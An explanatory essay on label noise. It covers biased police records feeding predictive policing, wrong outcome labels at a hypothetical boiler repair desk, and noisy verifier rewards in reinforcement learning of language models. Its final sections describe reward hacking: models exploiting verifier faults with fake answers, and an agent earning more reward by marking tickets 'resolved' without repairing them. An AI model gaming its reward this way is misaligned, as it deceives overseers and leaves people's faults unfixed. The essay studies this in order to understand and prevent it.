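
Predictive policing systems use past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford examined whether police departments had trained such systems on records from periods of unlawful policing. They identified 13 places in the United States that had used or developed predictive systems while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. They compared the dates and types of the records with what official investigators had found.

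In nine of the 13 places, there was evidence that records from those periods could have reached the systems. Chicago was the clearest case. Its police used arrest records, among other data, to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, and federal investigators had found a pattern of unlawful force and poor accountability in the same department. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the police had published too little about their systems to tell whether such records could have reached them.

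The study showed that the data overlapped, but it did not show that the predictions were wrong. Richardson and colleagues did not have the systems' code or outputs, so they couldn't retrain a model without the questionable records and compare the results. Their definition of "dirty data" also includes accurate records of unlawful acts. If an officer arrests someone without cause, the record of the arrest is true. The error comes from treating the arrest as evidence of a crime, and correcting the database would not fix it.

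In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used commercial system, to Oakland's police records of drug crimes. They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and census data. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the police records and the algorithm's predictions were concentrated in a few mostly non-white and poorer areas. Police who followed the predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

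PredPol objected that its customers did not use the product to predict drug crime. The company relied mainly on burglaries, car thefts and similar offences, which victims usually report. This is a fair objection to applying Lum and Isaac's figures to PredPol's customers, but it does not affect their wider finding that an algorithm that depends on crimes the police discover themselves can reproduce the pattern of enforcement.

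### When patrols create the records

Predictions can also change the records that later predictions depend on. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the database shows 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B because the police used to patrol A more. The police send out one patrol a day, and it finds one crime wherever it goes.

If the software always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, district A will have 160 recorded crimes after 100 days and district B will still have 40. A's share rises from 60% to 80%, and every patrol seems to have confirmed the forecast. If the software instead divides patrols in proportion to the records, A gains about 60 recorded crimes and B about 40. A's share stays at 60%, and the extra data makes the original error look better supported.

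Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The software draws a ball to decide where to send the patrol, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime.

Suppose a patrol is 10% more likely to find a crime in A than in B. A fair division would send about 52% of patrols to A. But in the model, the expected ratio of new A balls to new B balls is always 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so the ratio keeps growing until nearly all patrols go to A.

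Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that gives each discovery less weight the more often patrols visit the district where they made it. In the example with equal crime, 60 discoveries from 60% of the patrols and 40 from 40% both scale up to 100, so the districts look equal again. The correction requires a log of where patrols went, including days when they found nothing. A repair company that sends inspectors to the buildings with the most recorded leaks would need the same kind of log.

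Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In Ensign and colleagues' model, these reports reduced the runaway effect but did not remove it. They also introduce a different error, because people in some districts seldom report crimes. Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of victims, and found that software trained only on victims' reports sent too few patrols to those districts.

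The best field evidence against a harmful effect comes from a Los Angeles trial that randomly chose each day whether officers patrolled areas picked by an algorithm or by human analysts. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested under the two methods. Randomization makes this comparison stronger than a simulation, although two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, a predictive policing company. The trial's main limitation is that the analysts, like the algorithm, worked from police records. If those records were biased, both methods could have sent officers to the wrong places, and the trial would still have found no difference.

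### Predictive policing now

Several of the best-known American predictive policing systems have closed. Chicago stopped scoring people in 2019. RAND researchers had found that the 426 people on an early version of Chicago's list were no more likely to be shooting victims than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, and Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing two months later.

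In October 2023, the news site The Markup compared 23,631 predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes that people later reported there. Fewer than 100 matched. A Plainfield police captain said the department had hardly used the software, which weakens the argument that patrols had prevented the predicted crimes. Geolitica shut down at the end of that year, and SoundThinking, which sells its own software for directing patrols, took over some of Geolitica's staff and technology.

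Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Systems that predict where crime will happen remain legal. Amnesty International reported in the same month that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used some kind of predictive policing. In August 2025 the British government announced £4 million for an AI crime map of England and Wales, which it wants working by 2030. One purpose of the map is to help the police spot early signs of antisocial behaviour. Also in August 2025, the police inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, described the recording of crimes linked to antisocial behaviour as "unacceptably low".

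## What a model learns from wrong outcome labels

A repair desk's agent can choose repairs based on recorded outcomes, much as police use crime maps to send patrols where officers have recorded crime. The agent relies on a second model, which a developer trained on old tickets to predict whether a repair will work. The training data for each ticket consisted of what the desk knew at the start, such as the fault, the boiler's age and the team on duty, and the status a technician entered at the end. Researchers call errors in these recorded outcomes *label noise*.

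A model that learns as well as possible predicts the chance that a technician will write "resolved" (the *recorded chance*). But the agent needs the chance that the boiler will work (the *true chance*).

### From the true chance to the recorded chance

The Rogan–Gladen estimator works out the true share of repairs from the recorded share. It applies equally to a single kind of ticket, with chances in place of shares, and rearranging it gives

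recorded chance = J × true chance + false positive rate.

On a graph this is a straight line that starts at the false positive rate and rises with a slope of J.

At the repair desk, J is 0.60 and the false positive rate is 38.7%. If a top-up fixes 20% of boilers of some type, the chance of a recorded success is 0.60 × 20% + 38.7%, or 51%. An agent that treats anything above 50% as a likely success will order the top-up, even though top-ups fail on four out of five of these boilers.

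| True chance | Recorded chance at the repair desk | Recorded chance if 20% of successes and 20% of failures had the wrong status |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 20% |
| 20% | 51% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 80% | 87% | 68% |
| 100% | 99% | 80% |

To act only when a repair is more likely to work than not, the agent needs a cut-off of 69% on the recorded chance of success instead of 50%. A recorded chance of 50% corresponds to a true chance of only 19%. The mistake matters less for a cautious agent that uses a cut-off of 90%, which corresponds to a true chance of 86%.

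The errors also distort choices between two repairs. Suppose a top-up has a 40% chance of working and a new valve has a 90% chance. The model predicts 63% and 93%, so the valve seems to add 30 percentage points when it really adds 50. An agent that weighs this gain against the price of a valve will fit too few valves. If technicians make errors at the same rates for both repairs, any real difference shrinks to 60% of its size.

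### Uniform errors

The mathematical study of wrong labels largely goes back to Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). They imagined a customs official learning to recognize smugglers. The official sometimes overlooks hidden goods and sometimes finds contraband that someone else planted on an innocent traveller. In their model, each label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others and of the true answer. They required this probability to be below one half, because at one half the labels contain no information and above it they are wrong more often than right.

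With uniform errors, a true chance of 50% gives a recorded chance of exactly 50%, as the last column of the table shows. Every ticket's recorded chance is therefore on the same side of 50% as its true chance, so the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes about the records at a 50% cut-off also makes the fewest about what happened to the boilers.

Angluin and Laird also worked out how often a model will disagree with noisy labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the result in this form:

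measured disagreement = noise rate + true error × (1 − 2 × noise rate).

If 20% of labels are wrong, a model with a true error of 5% will have a measured error of 23%, and a model with a true error of 15% will have a measured error of 29%. The more accurate model still scores better, although both scores look poor.

Uniform noise makes learning slower. Angluin and Laird considered a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is always right, and calculated how many examples are enough to find a good one. For 1,000 rules, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, Diochnos proves a version of their result in which about 23,500 examples are enough if 20% of labels are wrong, and 212,000 if 40% are. A developer can therefore make up for uniform noise by collecting more examples.

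The repair desk's errors are far from uniform. Its technicians record 38.7% of failures as successes but only 1.4% of successes as failures.

### Errors that depend on the true outcome

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues analysed this kind of lopsided error in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assumed that the two error rates depend only on the true outcome and add up to less than one, which makes J positive. Their theory also assumes that the developer knows both rates, though in their experiments they tuned the rates like any other setting.

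Under these assumptions, the recorded chance always rises with the true chance, so the model still ranks the tickets correctly and only the cut-off is wrong. Natarajan and colleagues showed that the correct cut-off is half of (1 − false negative rate + false positive rate), which is 69% for the repair desk. A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them during training.

*Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) applies the theory to telling gamma rays from other particles and describes finding the cut-off as the only difficulty. The best model trained on the noisy labels has the same ROC curve as the best one trained on clean labels. The curve plots the share of real cases a model catches against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off.

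Whether the agent can use the uncorrected model therefore depends on what it does with the predictions. It can use the model to pick the 20 tickets most in need of a second visit, because it only needs the order. The model will mislead it if it has to decide whether each boiler needs a second visit.

The harm also depends on how many tickets have a true chance between 19% and 50%, because the model scores these above the 50% cut-off when they belong below it. If every outcome were certain in advance, no tickets would fall in that range. The model would give 39% to repairs certain to fail and 99% to repairs certain to succeed, and the cut-off would separate them perfectly.

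Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved more generally that when the available information determines the true answer, wrong labels leave the best classifier unchanged as long as the right label remains the most common one for each case. They tested this on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labeled by people. In its worst set of labels, 40% are wrong. A simple classifier trained as if every label were correct, using features from an existing image model, still got 95.7% of the test images right.

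That result is a poor guide to repair tickets, because it is much harder to tell from a ticket about falling pressure whether a top-up will work than to tell that a photograph of a horse shows a horse. Zhu and colleagues proved that when outcomes are uncertain, wrong labels are safe for every possible problem only if the errors are symmetric. With two outcomes, the two error rates must be equal for each kind of case and below one half.

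### Errors that depend on the case

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that uniform noise and noise that depends only on the true outcome do not vary with the other properties of individual examples. In practice, people mislabel some cases more often than others. For example, a blurry X-ray is easier to mislabel than a clear one (*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, 2026).

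The central formula still holds for each kind of ticket, but each kind now has its own J and its own false positive rate. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this general form. The graph now has a separate line for each kind of ticket, and tickets on different lines may not stay in order.

Suppose technicians record 99% of successful repairs as resolved. A top-up fixes only 5% of slow leaks, but technicians cannot see a slow leak in a twenty-minute visit, so they also record 90% of the failures as resolved. The recorded success rate is 90%. Resetting a thermostat works 80% of the time, and technicians record only 10% of the failures as resolved, because cold radiators are easy to notice. The recorded success rate is 81%. A model trained on these records ranks the top-up above the thermostat reset, even though the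 top-up rarely works and the reset usually does. Changing the model's cut-off cannot correct the ranking, because any cut-off that accepts the reset also accepts the top-up.

Error rates that vary between cases are not always so harmful. Menon and colleagues proved that wrong labels don't change the best classifier at a 50% cut-off if each case's label is equally likely to be wrong whichever outcome occurred, and that chance is below one half. The chance can differ from case to case. Like most of their theory, this result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to use it.

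Any cut-off other than 50% has to change with the share of labels that are wrong. If an agent wants to be 80% sure that a repair worked before it skips a follow-up call, the matching chance that the repair is recorded as successful is 74% for a kind of ticket with 10% wrong labels and 56% for a kind with 40%, so no single cut-off is right for both.

Menon and colleagues also found conditions under which wrong labels do not change the ranking. Roughly, both error rates must depend only on how likely success is, and must be higher the closer a case is to 50–50. The gap between the two rates must also not change in a way that favours the less promising cases. These conditions fit an honest annotator who makes more mistakes on harder cases. In one experiment, the researchers flipped about 30% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on digits that were easy to confuse. An ordinary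 regression model still classified 94% of the test digits correctly.

Slow leaks break these conditions, because a top-up is almost certain to fail and yet technicians nearly always record a success.

*Model-agnostic information transfer* requires the label to be informative for every kind of case, not just to agree with the truth on average. For the repair desk, this means J must be positive for each kind of ticket, which an overall J of 0.60 does not guarantee. Suppose technicians mark 90% of failed valve repairs "resolved" to stop the clock, but leave 20% of successful ones open because an invoice is missing. J for valve repairs is then −0.1, and successful valve repairs are marked "resolved" less often than failed ones.

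Deliberately falsified labels are not necessarily worse for a learner than careless errors. Diochnos describes a model in which chance decides which labels an adversary may flip, and the adversary then flips the ones that will do the most damage. In this model, a learner needs no more examples than it would with uniform noise at the same rate, provided one of the candidate rules is always right.

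That protection disappears if the adversary can also rewrite the rest of the example. A theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which Diochnos restates, implies that no learner can guarantee an error below 5% in every situation once an adversary controls 4.8% of the examples. A technician who falsifies a closure can usually falsify the note and the gauge reading too. Most technicians just want to finish work and aren't trying to sabotage a model, so the theorem describes a worst case, but it is a reason to distrust the other columns of a doubtful ticket.

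### Two teams with the same success rate

Suppose two teams each handle half of the desk's tickets, and each fixes the fault in 69% of its tickets. The north team records 10% of its failures as resolved, and the south team records 67%. Both record 1.4% of their successes as unresolved. Under the formula, the chance that a ticket is recorded as resolved is 71% for the north team and 89% for the south team.

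An agent that assigns each job to the team with the higher predicted success rate will send the work to the south team, which is less truthful. Tenants lose nothing at first, because the teams are equally good. But the desk's recorded success rate rises from 80% to 89% without any extra repairs, and a manager could easily take this as proof that the agent works.

The south team's real success rate could fall to 14%, and the team would still look slightly better than the north team, at 71.4% against 71.1%.

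If the north team were the better one, fixing 80% of its faults while the south team still fixed 69%, the agent would do harm from the start. Shifting the work from an equal split to the south team alone would lower the share of faults fixed from 74.5% to 69%, while raising the recorded success rate from 85% to 89%. The south team would also write a growing share of the tickets for the next round of training, so the overall false positive rate would move towards 67%.

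Some theory supports deleting the column that names the team. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed that when a model trains on a biased substitute for the true outcome, extra information can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. They recommend leaving out a feature if, after allowing for the other features, its correlation with the substitute and its correlation with the true outcome have opposite signs. Their example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for criminal behaviour. Because arrests depend partly on where police are deployed, neighbourhood can be more closely related to arrests than to behaviour, so the model may predict behaviour better without it.

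The team column meets this test if the north team is really better. But other columns can also reveal the team, such as the postcode or a phrase the team often uses in the notes. And a developer can't apply the test without knowing how a feature relates to the true outcome, which the tickets do not show.

The desk's validation sample can reveal the difference between the two teams without any new calls, but only if someone sorts the results by team. The pooled results hide it because the teams' error rates average out to almost exactly the desk's overall figures. Of the 400 "resolved" tickets that callers checked, about 178 would come from the north team, with 8 false closures, and about 222 from the south team, with 52.

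### Why the records cannot reveal their own error rates

It would be convenient to estimate the error rates from the 100,000 tickets themselves and skip the phone calls. In general this is impossible.

At the original desk, a top-up fixes 20% of a certain type of boiler, but 51% of those tickets have the status "resolved". At a hypothetical second desk, where technicians always keep accurate records, a top-up fixes 51% of these boilers. If the second desk's true chances of a fix also match the original desk's recorded chances for every other type of ticket, no statistical method can tell the two databases apart, however many tickets each desk collects.

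*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the problem in general terms. Noisy labels can be used to estimate only the combination of the error rates and the true probabilities of the outcomes, and many different pairs produce the same combination. Estimating the error rates from noisy labels alone therefore requires a further assumption.

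A common assumption is that the data contain some cases whose true outcome is practically certain. Suppose 500 tickets are for boilers with a broken pump, and the warehouse never sent out a replacement for any of them. None of those boilers can be working, so if 194 of the tickets are marked "resolved", the false positive rate is about 39%.

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, turned this idea into a method that finds such cases automatically. For each outcome, the software selects a group of cases that seem almost sure to have it, and counts the labels in that group. A larger group reduces the sampling error but lets in more doubtful cases. Their work gives what they believe are the first guarantees on the accuracy of such estimates for a limited number of examples.

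De Juan and colleagues show that when no case is certain, a bias can remain however large the sample is. If 10% of the desk's most hopeless-looking boilers were in fact working, the method would put the false positive rate at about 45% instead of 39%. The method also assumes that error rates depend only on the true outcome. The researchers say this assumption has worked in practice even where it was not strictly true, but the desk's two teams have very different error rates, and the method would produce a single figure for both.

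Latent class models compare several imperfect sources and do not need any cases whose true outcome is known for certain. Suppose the sources judge each boiler independently and have the same two error rates. There are then three unknowns, the true share of working boilers and the two error rates. Two sources supply only two separate figures, the share of boilers that both call fixed and the share on which they disagree. A third source supplies the missing figure. *InstanT* (2023) sets out a proof by Liu and colleagues that two such labels per case are too few and three are enough.

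*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) builds on the same principle and notes that researchers can easily get several labels by asking different language models. That may work well for judging the tone of a text, but it is a bad plan for repair tickets, because three models that read the same false note will probably all give the same wrong label. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) relies instead on outside measurements that are unaffected by whatever causes the reporting errors. The boiler's gas consumption would qualify, since a technician's bonus doesn't affect the meter reading.

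*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a method that needs no clean labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one of its image models estimated the share of wrong labels to within 1.5 percentage points after only two passes through the data, whether the true share was 0% or 58%. Once the model had learned nearly all of the labels, including the wrong ones, its estimates fell to between 54% and 96% of the true share.

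The method probably succeeded because an image usually leaves little doubt about its correct label, which is also why wrong image labels do less harm. A photograph of a horse labelled "ship" stands out among thousands of correctly labelled ships. The method did much worse when the mistakes were plausible. On a related set with human labels, it found 54% of the errors between broad groups of objects, but only 28% of those within a group. A false closure with a matching note is a very plausible error, so a count of this kind would at best give the desk a minimum number of errors.

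### Why held-out records and more data do not help

Developers normally test a model on records they kept out of its training. This catches a model that merely memorized its examples, but it does not reveal wrong labels, because the held-out tickets come from the same technicians as the training tickets.

Suppose 30,000 of the desk's tickets are difficult, with a 20% true chance of repair, and the other 70,000 are easy, with a 90% chance, which gives 69,000 real repairs, as before. A model trained on the records estimates a 51% chance for the difficult tickets and 93% for the easy ones, so with a 50% cut-off it predicts "resolved" for all of them. A model with accurate estimates would predict that the difficult repairs fail.

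| Model | Accuracy on held-out records | Accuracy on the boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts success for every ticket | 80.0% | 69% |
| Predicts failure for the 30,000 difficult tickets | 79.6% | 87% |

A developer who chooses by held-out accuracy will pick the much worse model. If the label errors were uniform, a large enough test set would rank the models correctly, because under Angluin and Laird's formula the model with higher true accuracy also has higher measured accuracy.

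Checking the model's calibration does not expose wrong labels either, because the check compares predictions with the recorded status. Of the tickets to which the model gives a 51% chance of being resolved, 51% do have the status "resolved". *Debiased Inference* warns that ignoring label errors can bias later results even when more than 90% of the labels are right.

Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, trained models on subject labels from the US Department of Energy's large database of scientific documents. Staff and software had assigned these labels during normal operations. Vasquez scored the models with micro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and wrong labels. For broad subjects, the best models scored about 0.64 on held-out labels from the same database, but only about 0.37 on 1,000 hand-checked documents.

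Only one person checked those 1,000 documents, so some of the gap may reflect that person's judgement. For narrower keywords the score fell from 0.54 to 0.03, but Vasquez also scored the models more strictly on the checked documents, so wrong labels cannot explain the whole drop. The models still ranked the keywords better than a simple baseline would.

Testing a model against a different column of the same database only partly solves the problem. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that the result depends heavily on which substitute outcome the tester chooses. A model may also pass the test while mainly predicting something it should not. At the repair desk, that could be which team writes the ticket.

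Collecting more tickets can even make the model's decisions worse. Each difficult ticket has a chance of just under 51% of being marked "resolved". With 100 of these tickets, the share marked "resolved" falls below 50% by chance more than 40% of the time, and the model then correctly predicts failure. With 10,000 tickets, this happens about 9% of the time. With a million, the chance is practically zero, so the model almost always wrongly predicts success.

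Zhu and colleagues proved a limit on how well any method can do with noisy labels alone. Their bound on the extra error relative to the best possible classifier has two parts, and only the first shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second depends on the share of cases in which the labels give little or no sign of the right answer, or favour the wrong one. With two possible outcomes, it equals half of that share in the worst case. If a fifth of the desk's tickets were like this, no method could be guaranteed to come within 10 percentage points of the best classifier, however many tickets the desk had.

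## What an agent learns when the record is its reward

An agent trained by reinforcement learning attempts the work itself, and its actions help determine the status recorded on each ticket, whereas a model that predicts the results of repairs has no influence on the tickets it learned from. If the reward is 1 for a ticket marked "resolved" and 0 for anything else, the agent can get more reward by repairing more boilers or by getting more tickets marked "resolved" while the boilers are still broken.

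Most experiments on faulty rewards come from mathematics and programming. Researchers favor these subjects because they can easily establish the true outcome of many thousands of attempts, which they cannot do for boiler repairs. An automatic check, called a *verifier*, compares an answer with a key or runs a program against tests, and the agent gets a reward if the check passes. At the repair desk, the ticket status determines the reward in the same way.

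### Training on groups of attempts

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a close variant. One round has four steps.

1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
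4. Training makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the agent tries a simulated boiler ticket eight times, and five attempts end in "resolved". If "resolved" earns a reward of 1 and any other ending earns 0, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The five resolved attempts then each have an advantage of 0.77, and the other three each have −1.29. If two of the five closed the ticket without a repair, training reinforces them as much as the three real repairs. If all eight attempts end in "resolved", every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the ticket.

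### How Youden's index sets the direction of learning

Only differences within the group count, so the important quantity is Youden's index, J, which is the share of successes that earn the reward minus the share of failures that do.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to work out how the share of wrong attempts changes during training. In their simplest case, every attempt at a task is either right or wrong, and *p* is the chance that it is wrong. Then

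rate of change of *p* = −η × (J ÷ σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where η (eta) is the size of the training steps and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, the wrong share shrinks towards nothing. If J is zero, the wrong share stands still, apart from chance. If J is below zero, the wrong share grows until almost every attempt is wrong. The last two factors make learning slow when nearly all attempts are wrong or nearly all are right, because few groups then contain both kinds.

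At the repair desk, J is 0.60, 31% of repairs fail and σ is 0.40, so J ÷ σ is 1.5. With perfect records it would be 2.2. By this calculation, an agent rewarded by the desk's tickets would at first learn about 69% as fast as it would with perfect records, and the false closures would have little effect beyond using some more of the developer's computing time.

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 others for validation, with eight attempts per problem in each round. Their software ran the tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random, with a chosen probability for each kind of error. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

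| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the equation predicts. The fall at −0.1 may be steeper than it should be because the training software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, and those extra false negatives would have lowered J further.

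The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ because σ differs. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a false positive rate of 70% means that most attempts earn the reward whether or not they are correct, and J ÷ σ is 0.68. If the false negative rate is 70% instead, rewards are rare but always deserved. J ÷ σ is then 1.56, so the wrong share at first shrinks more than twice as fast. The repair desk's errors are mostly false positives, which slow learning more than false negatives do.

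In theory, any J above zero leads to the same final accuracy, and noise only delays reaching it. The experiment is weak evidence that final accuracy is the same, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

A developer should also check whether the equation's assumptions fit the job. The equation assumes that training steps are small, that each round uses new attempts by the current model, and that the model sometimes gets the task right, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce. It also assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers often add one, called a KL penalty, and with a positive J the wrong share then settles between its original level and zero.

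The most important assumption at the repair desk is that the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, not on how the agent made it.

### Why experiments on noisy rewards disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that moderate noise caused small losses in programming. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for mathematics and database queries. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that the damage depended on the model and the subject.

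| Study | Models and tasks | Errors in the reward | Loss compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems | Reversed test results for a whole group of attempts, redrawn each time | Within 1 point up to 20% noise, 2.0 points at 30%, much more from 40% |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition-style problems | The model's own wrong answers in the answer key, the same every time | 1.5 points at 10% noise, rising to 9.8 at 100% |
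| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on 600 questions | Human mistakes affecting 62% of the questions | 5.7 to 12.1 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles | The model's most frequent wrong answer in the key, the same every time | Small in most settings up to 30% noise; from 50%, large for Llama and for Qwen on graph puzzles |

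The losses Plesner and colleagues report are uncertain because they validated on only 90 problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Their main experiment also used a mild kind of error, in which the verifier reverses the results of a whole group of attempts. If this happens 10% of the time, the advantages push training in the right direction in 90% of rounds and in the wrong direction in 10%, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. At 30% noise, 40% is left, and at 50% none is. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm. At 10% noise, the best validation score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, although only two runs tested individual reversals.

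Zhu and Kang found that training a model on wrong answers worked no better than rewarding it just for putting its answer in a box. Other researchers had claimed that a model could learn almost as well from an entirely wrong answer key as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang rechecked that key and found that at least 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were right, often because the problem had several valid answers or the same answer could be written in two ways. They removed these answers before training the model.

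Zhu and Kang's database experiment is the closest of the four to company records, because the errors came from people doing ordinary work. Each item in the BIRD collection pairs a question in plain English with a database query that is supposed to answer it. They drew 600 items at random. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, and they corrected 372 items. On a test set that others had corrected separately, models trained on the corrected items did better in every comparison than models trained on the original versions.

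Zhu and Kang also tried to make up for noisy training data with better algorithms. One adjusts the learning signal for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate. With half the mathematics answers wrong, none of five improved algorithms beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean answers. On the database questions, models trained with the noise correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on clean data. The correction assumes that errors occur at random, but these errors were tied to particular questions.

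That difference explains much of the disagreement. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 tickets, sees each one nine times, and gets the wrong reward 30% of the time. If the errors are independent each time, wrong rewards outnumber right ones on about 100 tickets after nine passes and on fewer than 20 after 25. If the errors persist, the same 300 tickets give the wrong reward every time, however long training continues. Plesner and colleagues say their experiments do not model lasting blind spots in a verifier, but company records have them. An old ticket that was falsely closed has the same status every time it is used in training, and if a top-up can be recorded as a repair, the next one can be too.

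Errors do even more harm when they match what the model already tends to do. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment, the wrong answers in the answer key came from the model itself, so it received 149% more reward with the wrong key than with the right one. The model became more confident in its old mistakes and explored less, which Zhu and Kang call a confirmation bias loop.

Persistence cannot be the whole explanation, because Rahman and colleagues' errors also persisted and also came from the model, yet Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to earlier training on similar material, and extra training on mathematical text and worked reasoning did make a small Llama model more robust. Without that extra training, a Llama model's training reward on mathematics followed almost the same curve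 whatever share of the answers was wrong, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the problem.

Persistent false positives did almost no harm in a further experiment. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small programming model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests per problem. The original tests accepted many wrong programs, and training reward was 8.37 points higher under the original tests. Yet on new problems the first copy was only 0.20 points worse than the second, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

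The wrong programs Zhang found were ordinary attempts that happened to pass because one problem's tests had a gap. The untrained model already wrote programs like them, and they did not become more common during training. A gap in one problem's tests doesn't help with the next problem, so the model had no general trick to learn. Zhang limits the finding to short training of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At the repair desk, a mistyped address that closes the wrong ticket is probably a similarly harmless error. But if anyone can set the status field to "resolved", an agent can use that trick on every ticket.

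### Errors the agent can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using verifiers that had the right answers but each contained one deliberate fault. Random faults slowed learning but had little effect on the models' final performance. The same was true of most false negatives, which the models learned to avoid. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model began answering in Chinese.

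False positives that depended on the form of the answer were worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

The two words had such different effects because models solved the problems differently when they used each one. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly did the sum properly and put the word in front. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues then tested many three-token phrases as triggers. If a phrase was common at the start and usually accompanied wrong answers, training tended to collapse. If it was common but usually accompanied right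 answers, accuracy levelled off too early. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers mostly disappeared before training could reinforce them.

The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the result. In one test, accuracy levelled off when the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to overshoot or undershoot. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the overall error rate nor J is enough to predict the effect of training. Gupta and Joshi reach the same view across their 58 studies, and conclude that the most important factor is whether the model can find an error and reproduce it.

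### Closing a ticket without a repair

Suppose the repair desk's agent can set the status itself, as the technicians do. A genuine attempt fixes the boiler 70% of the time, and the desk's usual error rates apply to it. The chance that it earns the reward is

0.70 × 0.986 + 0.30 × 0.387 = 0.81.

If the agent skips the repair and marks the ticket "resolved", it earns the reward every time. Its average reward is then 1.00, compared with 0.81 when it attempts the repair, even though J is 0.60. Even an agent that fixed every boiler would average only 0.986.

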